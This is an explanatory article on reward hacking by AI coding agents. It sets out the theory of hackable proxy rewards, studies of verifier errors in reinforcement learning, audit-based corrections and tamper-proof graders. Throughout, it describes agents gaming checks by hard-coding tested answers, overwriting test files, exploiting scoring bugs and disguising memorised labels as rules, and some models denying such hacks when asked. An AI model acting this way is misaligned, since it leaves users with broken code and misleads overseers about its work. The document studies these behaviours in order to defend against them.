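# Deterministic checks against reward hacking by AI agents

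## How an agent can pass a check without doing the task

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent raises its measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. It can occur wherever a program decides whether the agent has succeeded. Developers rely on such programs in both training and testing because they can grade far more attempts than people could. One proposed remedy is to use a deterministic check, an automatic procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and to prevent the agent from altering it. How much this helps depends on how training uses verdicts to shape the agent's behaviour, and on what a verdict can establish.

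### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a function in a software library reads written dates and crashes on 29 February. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, receives a user's bug report and the code, with an instruction to fix the bug. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action at each step. In current agents, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next action and then draws one, so the same agent may try to fix the same bug in different ways on different runs.

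When the agent stops, a verifier scores the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the usual method, as used in a benchmark of bugs from real open-source projects. The verifier runs tests that failed before the repair, to check that the bug is fixed, and tests that already passed, to check that the repair didn't break something else. The repair counts only if all these tests pass. For the date function, one test might feed in 29 February 2024 and compare the output with the right answer, while a few dozen others feed in ordinary dates.

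A check's verdict can serve as a reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, and an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the network so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable. When the rewards come from an automatic verifier, such as a test suite or an answer key, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits RLVR with many of the recent gains in AI reasoning.

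The algorithm receives only a 1 or a 0, and it reinforces whatever preceded the 1, whether or not that was a repair. The agent may have corrected the leap-year logic, or it may have added a line of code that looks for the exact text "29 February 2024" and returns the answer the test expects. In the second case, the function will still crash on 29 February 2028. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that passing tests is a proxy for working code in the same way that user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

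### Accepted errors and false rejections

A repair is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts it or refuses it, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair is correct** | Reward for real work | False rejection |
| **Repair is wrong** | Accepted error | No reward, and rightly |

Both kinds of mistake are common in the field's most widely used test suites. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That figure overstates how often the tests accept wrong repairs, because some rejections concerned style and project conventions. Other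 rejected repairs left the reported bug in place or broke other code. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share for current models may well differ.

Tests on the same benchmark also rejected correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected functionally correct solutions. METR's maintainers found a valid fix among the rejected ones for only one of 27 issues, but their sample was small, and OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed.

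SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, was no better. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require implementation details that the task description never mentions. Others barely exercise the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. Changing a test suite to prevent one of these problems can easily cause the other.

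An accepted error need not be a hack. An agent may attempt an honest repair, leave a bug that no test covers, and still receive a reward of 1. The training algorithm treats this attempt the same as the line that looks for "29 February 2024". The next section covers whether accepted errors then multiply. People who measure reward hacking define it differently. NIST, the US standards institute, asks only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, because a score earned in an unintended way is misleading whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. Studies of a model's honesty need a narrower test, which is whether the agent went against something it could reasonably have known.

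### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that training actually uses. Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π, the total true reward it collects on average, and J̃(π) for its proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

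J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

The rewards are hackable if at least one change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, a coding agent might follow a policy that repairs 60% of its bugs and passes the tests on exactly those. A second policy might write special cases for the tested inputs, passing the tests on 95% of the bugs but repairing only 5%. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0.60 to 0.95 and lowers the true return from 0.60 to 0.05.

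Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight fixed plans, so an incomplete proxy is sometimes safe.

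The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. For example, the robot could toss a coin, then clean the attic on heads and nothing on tails. On average, this plan scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the worse plan gets the higher proxy score.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of them values every policy the same or both rank all policies identically. The proof is short for policies that can also depend on the past. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A blend follows the best policy with probability λ and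 the worst otherwise. Any policy π does exactly as well as the blend with λ = α on the proxy, and as the blend with λ = β on the true reward, for some α and β. If α and β differed, the blend halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

For policies that look only at the current state, the proof relies on the fact that expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If the returns under the proxy and the true reward slope in different directions, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Hacking remains possible even among policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy, or among policies with almost no randomness. But if the policies come from a finite list, every true reward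 has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

The word "stochastic" in the theorem describes the agent. A test suite that returns the same verdict every time is still a reward function, so the theorem applies to it. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the policies open to the agent or limiting how hard training optimises. A gate, which blocks certain actions before they take effect, is one way to limit the policies. But the agent can still randomise over the remaining actions, so the theorem applies to those too, and a gate gives full protection only if it removes every action on which the proxy and true reward disagree.

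The theorem shows whether hacking is possible, but not how likely a given model is to do it. The paper that proposes the definition acknowledges that it is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the only reversal involves behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but still had more trouble than expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. The team suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. When it fine-tuned models directly, the GPT-OSS family generalised hacking much more readily.

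### Exploiting a check and tampering with it

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a programming environment built to make reward hacking easy. An agent in it can write the expected answers to the test cases into its program, or it can edit the test files. Both earn the reward. In the first case, the check runs as designed but does not detect that the program handles only the tested inputs. In the second, the agent changes the check itself. This is called reward tampering, which also covers changes to the inputs that a check reads or to the record of its results.

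Evaluators have seen both in practice. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task setup, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them. NIST describes a borderline case in which agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched a project's version history and found information about the later state of the code. Reading the history changes nothing, so it is an exploit under the definition above, although the agents seem to have taken information they weren't meant to have rather than used a gap in the tests.

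Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary somewhat imprecise. If the reward function could take the state of the test files into account, it could penalise any edit to them, and tampering would become another behaviour that a check could catch or miss. The distinction is still useful because tampering and other reward hacking need very different remedies. More thorough tests don't help against an agent that can overwrite them. Isolating the grader from the agent, which a later section covers, prevents this but doesn't catch a repair that works on only one date.

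### What "deterministic" promises

A check is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Whether a check meets this definition depends on what counts as input. If one of the tests for the date function reads today's date from the computer, the suite may pass the same repair on most days and fail it on the last day of February. Setting the clock to a fixed date, or counting the date as part of the input, makes the suite deterministic again. Library versions, network responses and random seeds must also be fixed or counted as input.

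A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same work, but that result can be wrong. For example, a check that accepts everything is deterministic and never rejects correct work, but it is useless because it also accepts all incorrect work. A check that rejects everything is deterministic and useless too, even though it never accepts incorrect work. A designer who wants few errors of either kind therefore needs to take separate steps to prevent them.

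An agent's work can pass an error-free check and still not be what the designer wanted, because the check decides only against a specification, the explicit statement of what counts as success. Suppose the specification for the date function requires a right answer for every valid date, and a check enforces this without error. The user may also have wanted a clear message for impossible dates such as 29 February 2023, but never written that down. A repair that returns nonsense for such dates still meets the specification. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found related mismatches, including task descriptions that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce and descriptions that contradict the tests.

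A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same inputs. People can therefore settle a dispute over a result by running the check again, and an engineer who finds that the check accepted an error can reproduce it and correct the test. But until someone corrects the test, a trick that worked once will work every time.

A language model that judges a repair by answering "accept" or "refuse" is often not deterministic, even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness enters when the model draws each word from a probability distribution. At zero the model always takes the most probable word, which should make its verdicts repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges from the Gemini and Claude families repeatedly at temperature zero on three benchmarks. Verdicts varied at a rate of 0.13% for the steadiest judge and 5% to 10% for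 the least steady. On close calls the rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared settings for two smaller OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to changes in batch size, a finding quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Because computers round their arithmetic, a different batch size can change the order of the additions and hence the last digits of a result. When two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks. The verdict on an agent's repair can therefore depend on how many other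 people are using the service at that moment. The lab has released code that removes this source of variation, so with some engineering, a judge that runs on a frozen model can be deterministic without being rule-based. It would then give the same verdict each time it saw the same input, even if that verdict was wrong.

The thin test suite for the date function is deterministic, provided that someone has fixed the clock and the other inputs. The agent still passed it with a single line of code that didn't do the task.

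A random human audit is not deterministic, for two reasons. If a maintainer reads one repair in ten, chosen at random, chance determines which repairs are read and, to some extent, whether they are approved. When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, the maintainers approved only 68% of them, though the conditions were somewhat artificial because they reviewed old versions of the code without their usual automatic tools. Although the audit is the least repeatable of the three checks, it may be the closest to what the user wanted. It can catch what the thin test suite cannot, because a person who reads the code will notice a line that mentions one particular leap day.

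### How often current models do it

Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December 2026, with reward hacking among its 17 benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. Several other developers' models reached double figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate was nearly 80 times the lowest, although all the models were available to customers in the same month.

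Gray Swan's report, as TechRadar quotes it, sets the target for the hacking rate very close to zero because agents have chances to hack many times a day. If each chance is independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% probability of hacking at least once in a hundred chances, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% has a probability above 98%.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments in ten categories and in most of them planted a clue that led to a forbidden answer. Averaged over the categories, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47% for GPT-6 Astra (an earlier model than the one Gray Swan tested) and 78% for Grok 4.7. In the same order, the rates were 0%, 0% and 15% in software engineering, and 62%, 90% and 98% in mathematical research, where the assignment was to prove an open conjecture.

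Even the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, made a large difference for some models. The average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when the researchers replaced Meta's harness with a general one. Each percentage therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and set of opportunities. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

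The evidence is mixed on whether the problem worsens as models improve. The *CheatBench* results suggest that it may, since two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer ones did and acted on fewer of those they found. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it analysed on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time, but that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI's explanation is that the behaviour depends heavily on the developer's training techniques, including alignment training.

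## Why a repeatable check can reward an agent for getting worse

If hacking depends mainly on how developers train a model, as AISI suspects, it matters how a verifier's mistakes affect training. A test suite that accepts a wrong repair once will accept it every time, and the agent earns a reward each time. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when such a verifier raises an agent's reward while making the agent worse at its task, and how much a developer can learn about the problem from the verdicts alone.

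### Reward can rise while correct work falls

Two numbers describe the agent at any point in training. The acceptance probability p is the chance, averaged over tasks, that the verifier accepts a response. It equals the average reward. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues count every accepted error as a hack, even an honest mistake. They also assume that the verifier never rejects correct work, so a response is correct with probability p(1 − q) and wrong but accepted with probability pq.

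Suppose that early in training a coding agent passes its tests on 50% of attempts, and 20% of the passing repairs are wrong. It then makes correct repairs on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of attempts. Later it passes on 70% of attempts, but 50% of the passing repairs are wrong, so it makes correct repairs on 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of attempts. The reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, although the agent fixes fewer bugs. Wrong repairs that pass the tests have grown from 10% to 35% of all attempts.

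To find out when training follows such a path, Moya and colleagues model it as gradient flow. The network's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest, without the noise that comes from sampling a limited number of responses. Write ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change. Correct work then changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇. The first term is the correct work gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correct work lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong. Correct work falls whenever

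pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

Training produces a later policy that earns more reward but does less correct work than an earlier one if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. The proof relies on gradient flow moving the parameters only while p is rising, so any fall in correct work comes with a rise in reward. When such a pair exists, ordinary training has produced a case of the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability.

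If p and q in the example move from their early to their late values at constant speed over one unit of time, then ṗ = 0.2 and q̇ = 0.3. At the start, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the gain is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so correct work increases slightly. The loss overtakes the gain after one twelfth of the time, and by the end the loss is 0.21 and the gain is 0.10. A developer who measured true correctness only in the first few steps would have seen a slight improvement.

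### Two forces behind the growth of errors

Training can't adjust one response in isolation, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues sort responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions g for correct responses, h for accepted errors and n for rejected responses. The log odds that an accepted response is wrong, log(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

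p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The term q‖h − g‖² is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. Suppose most rejected repairs of the date function crash on the tested date. Learning to return the right answer for that date favours correct repairs over rejected ones, but it may favour the special-case line that looks for "29 February 2024" even more. If the agent instead learns the calendar rules, real repairs gain more than special cases do, so leakage is negative and counteracts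 the hack bias.

The smallest case has one task and one response of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable weight. Leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2q, so whichever accepted response is already more common becomes more common. The hacked share therefore grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below.

Moya and colleagues also simulated tasks with known answers, where they could compute every gradient exactly. In these simulations, leakage started at −1 and the bias at 4q, which puts the initial tipping point at q = 0.25. When the hacked share started at 0.1, reward and correct work rose together. From 0.3, correct work rose at first and then fell. From 0.5, it fell throughout. With the starting share kept at 0.3, changing only the features of the rejected responses, which earn no reward, determined whether and when correct work declined. It declined early in training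 when those features set the leakage at +1, later at −1 and not at all at −3.

The formula applies only to a single moment, because the three directions change as the network learns. A hacked share that is growing now may not keep growing.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, without other knowledge of which responses are correct, no program can use the training record to guarantee that it will detect errors that the check has accepted, identify them, or reduce them without losing correct work. This holds even when the record contains every task, response and verdict, and the network's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

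The proofs compare two worlds that differ only in which accepted responses are really correct. In the detection proof, every accepted response is correct in one world, and some are wrong in the other. Training starts in both worlds from the same network and uses the same random draws. The agent therefore gives the same first response, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The next step also starts from identical networks, so the two records match at every step. A monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of catching accepted errors in one world equals its chance of a false alarm in the other.

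Knowing that errors exist doesn't help a monitor find them. Suppose some accepted responses are correct and others are wrong, and a second world has the same responses with those labels swapped. Both worlds contain errors and produce the same record. Any prediction the monitor makes about an accepted response is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them it errs with probability one half or more.

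Moya and colleagues use the term selective control for lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct work. A developer might attempt this without identifying the errors, by adding a correction to each training update, but swapping the labels shows that success can't be guaranteed here either. The record is the same in both worlds, so the update is too, yet the responses it must make rarer in one world are the ones it must not make rarer in the other.

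This limit applies to a common safeguard, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty restricts how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. It can pull a model that has become more accurate back towards its original errors.

How much these limits matter in practice depends on their assumptions. One is that the verifier stays fixed. If someone adds tests halfway through training, the new verdicts may distinguish possible worlds that the old ones could not. The limits also assume that the verifier never rejects correct work, but they hold without this assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds possible worlds. The most important assumption is that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the verdicts, when people usually do. For example, it is logically possible that the special case for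 one date is a proper repair and real leap-year logic is a hack, but no programmer would take that seriously. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor with such knowledge can succeed on particular tasks, but they rule out a guarantee based on the verdicts alone, however many there are. Rerunning a deterministic check adds no information, because it repeats a verdict already on record.

### How audits break the limit

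An audit supplies the missing knowledge by having a person or a more reliable check determine whether an accepted response is correct. This rules out every world inconsistent with the result. Lowering the probability of the errors that audits expose can also lower the probability of correct responses, because responses share parameters. This happened at first in one of the simulations.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove any part of the correction that would change how fast p grows, and call the result projected audit correction. At any given moment, acceptance then rises as fast as it would have without the correction. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so whatever the correction takes from accepted errors, it adds to accepted correct responses.

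They also bound the hacked share over time. Let λ be the strength of the correction, κ a lower limit on how effectively it acts, and D an upper limit on the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. Then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial share of errors decays exponentially, and the bound settles at D/4λκ. If D is 1 and λκ is 5, it settles at 5%. The guarantee holds only if audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces and the correction stays effective throughout. With fewer audits, a developer can choose accepted responses at random and weight each error found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If one response in four is audited, each error found counts four times. This estimate is right on average but noisy when audits are rare.

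Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. A response was correct only if every replacement was right, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. They then trained it for 20 rounds with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

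The verifier in this experiment was a fixed comparison of two digits, so it was fully repeatable, yet it rewarded the model for abandoning the task. After ordinary training, it accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training included audits of every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

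The researchers had planted the shortcut and trained the model to use it before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Their audits were also always right. Human auditors are less reliable, as METR's trial with maintainers showed.

### Models that list answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut that nobody had planted. They gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applied the model's answer to the same trains and checked that the labels came out right. Some models skipped the rule and listed the label for each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as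 a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars.

To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time after renaming every train and car. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The table shows the results for three models on the hardest 250 of the 1,000 tasks. The last column is the sum of the other two.

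| Model | Still correct after renaming | Correct only with the original names | Passes the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The original check ranks the three models in the reverse of their true order. Extra computation made the problem worse for GPT-5 mini, which took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

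Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the models trained without it took none. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that did undergo RLVR took no shortcuts either. Their controlled experiment gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, rewarding the first through the original check and the second through the check with renaming. In the first copy, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

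In this experiment correct work stopped increasing but didn't fall, and further gains in reward came from shortcuts. Another deterministic check fixed this because its designers used a fact about correct answers that the original check left out: a real rule doesn't depend on what the trains are called. That fact came from outside the training record, and Moya and colleagues say a guarantee needs such outside knowledge.

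### A test suite with ordinary gaps

Listing the labels works on every training task, whereas each gap in a typical test suite lets through a few wrong programs for one problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in an experiment with preregistered main comparisons and criteria for judging them.

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on the same 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a public collection. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other was rewarded for passing a separate, automatically generated suite of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang then used the larger suite to score both copies on problems they had not trained on.

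During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger suite. On the new problems, the copy trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher than the copy trained on the original tests. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both copies did better than the model they started from. Of the programs that the original tests rewarded, 14.5% failed the larger suite in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter. Judged by the larger suite, the share of rewarded programs that were hacks was substantial but barely changed, and correct work increased.

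Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty tests in the larger suite. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate hacking. Among programs that passed the original tests, most of the recurring mistakes were at least as common before training as after. This suggests that the reward selected errors the models were already making and did not teach them new ones.

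Two other model families gave similar results. Zhang also trained these models for twice as long, and the share of the reward that came from accepted errors still didn't grow, though for one family the test could easily have missed a modest rise. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result may not carry over to current agents working on large projects.

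The study also offers a way to find the gaps before training that takes little compute. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both suites on them. The fraction of programs that passed the smaller suite but failed the larger one, out of all that passed the smaller, predicted which problems would have the most accepted errors during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of those errors.

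### Random errors and repeated errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that training can tolerate a good deal of verifier error. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with deliberately corrupted verdicts. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a group of attempts at a problem with a chosen probability. The model's score on validation problems stayed within one percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only a few runs. At a 20% error rate, the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

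Training can tolerate some inverted groups because the average push on the model still points the right way as long as the probability of inversion, ε, is below 50%. An inverted group pushes the model in the wrong direction as hard as a correct group would have pushed it in the right one, so the average push is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. That leaves 60% of the force at an error rate of 20% and none at 50%.

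This reasoning assumes that the verifier's errors are drawn afresh on each attempt. A wrong program that passes once will then probably fail the next time, so no particular wrong program earns a steady reward. A deterministic verifier repeats its errors, so they never average out. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. Making a check repeatable therefore removes the random errors, which harm training least, and leaves the repeated ones, which an agent can learn to exploit.

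The pattern of errors mattered even in their own experiments. At the same error rate of 10%, inverting single attempts or single test results appeared to do more damage than inverting whole groups, although most of these comparisons used only one or two runs. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, so the errors depended on what the program looked like. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

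In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to correct for verifier error instead of tolerating it. They estimate how often a verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, then adjust the training updates to compensate. This improved reasoning with real verifiers as well as with artificial noise, so average error rates can be useful even when the errors aren't truly random. But they can't give the guarantee that Moya and colleagues rule out, because you can know that a verifier accepts 15% of wrong programs without knowing which ones.

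A verifier's average acceptance rates can also be misleading. Zhang summarises a theory by Rad and colleagues that wrong answers die out as long as the verifier accepts correct work more often than wrong work. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, accepted errors took over even though the two-digit verifier met that condition at the start. It accepted all correct responses and, judging by the mixture used for fine-tuning, fewer than half of the wrong ones.

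### Errors that work on many tasks

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the errors in Zhang's test suite were just as persistent and did little measurable harm. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose that the outcome depends on how widely the verifier accepts the same mistake. They trained a very small network on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The verifier always accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer for each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

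Before training, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, with large differences between runs. The difference between the two setups was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one.

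The cause is that all the problems share the same network parameters. Training on a problem whose check accepts a given wrong answer makes the network more likely to give that answer everywhere, and training on a problem whose check rejects it makes the network less likely to. If a mistake is rewarded on only one problem, training on the other 63 therefore makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the mistake no longer mattered.

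The larger experiments fit this account. Copying the hint passed Moya and colleagues' verifier on every prompt, listing the labels passed the original check on every training task, and both shortcuts spread. The errors in Zhang's study were specific to single problems, and their share stayed flat. Li and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Zhang's suite and a study in which a model edited the test file, but offer it as a hypothesis they have not tested on language models. In their setting, the size of the training steps also affected whether errors grew or shrank.

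If the hypothesis holds, counting a verifier's errors is a poor way to decide which ones to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. After training, the networks were right 98.7% of the time with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, and the gap grew to 38 points with larger training steps. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the reward curve would not have revealed the worse repair.

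The line that looks for "29 February 2024" is useless on any other bug. But an agent that habitually hard-codes the expected answers would pass wherever it can see the tests, and one that overwrites the test files would pass wherever it can write to them.

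## Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent can overwrite its tests only if it has write permission, so the obvious remedy is to remove that permission. A similar problem arose in computer security when many users began to share one machine and the operating system had to keep each user's programs away from other users' files. The solution was the reference monitor, a part of the system that decides whether a program may read or change a file. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, required that the system invoke the monitor on every access, that no program be able to alter it, and that it be small enough for people to examine completely.

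### The demands applied to a coding agent

An agent cannot override a check that meets all of Anderson's requirements. In the date function example, "always invoked" means that the agent can earn a reward only through a completed test run. Missing results must therefore count as failures, since a scoring program that passes any run without a reported error would also reward a run that never started. If the check is a gate, every action has to pass through it, whichever tool the agent uses.

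The agent must not be able to alter the test files, the program that runs them, the expected answers, the clock and libraries they rely on, or the file that holds the result. Coding adds a difficulty because the verifier has to run the agent's repair to test it, so the agent's code executes during grading with whatever permissions the grader gives it. Locking the test files while the agent works does not protect them during grading.

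Smallness is the hardest requirement to meet. A few dozen tests for the date function fit on a page or two, but their verdict also depends on the test framework, the language interpreter and the operating system. These are all part of the trusted base, meaning the code, hardware and data that must be right for the verdict to be reliable. Nobody examines all of that for a bug fix. Even proof checkers, which their designers deliberately keep small, have had flaws.

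Making a check deterministic doesn't stop an agent from tampering with it. A test suite can give the same verdict every time and still sit in a folder that the agent can edit.

### Why an optimiser has a reason to tamper

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the reward that the agent observes. Each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

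R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)).

When the check works properly, the true and observed rewards are equal. If the agent overwrites the tests and leaves the date function broken, the true reward is 0 but the observed reward is 1. Training on the observed reward favours overwriting, because overwriting earns 1 every time while honest attempts sometimes fail.

The definition also covers cases where nobody has tampered with the check. In one of the paper's examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

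Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can't learn which rewards to distrust without some assumption about how rewards are corrupted. Any world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function compensates, so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true returns over t steps in the two worlds add up to t.

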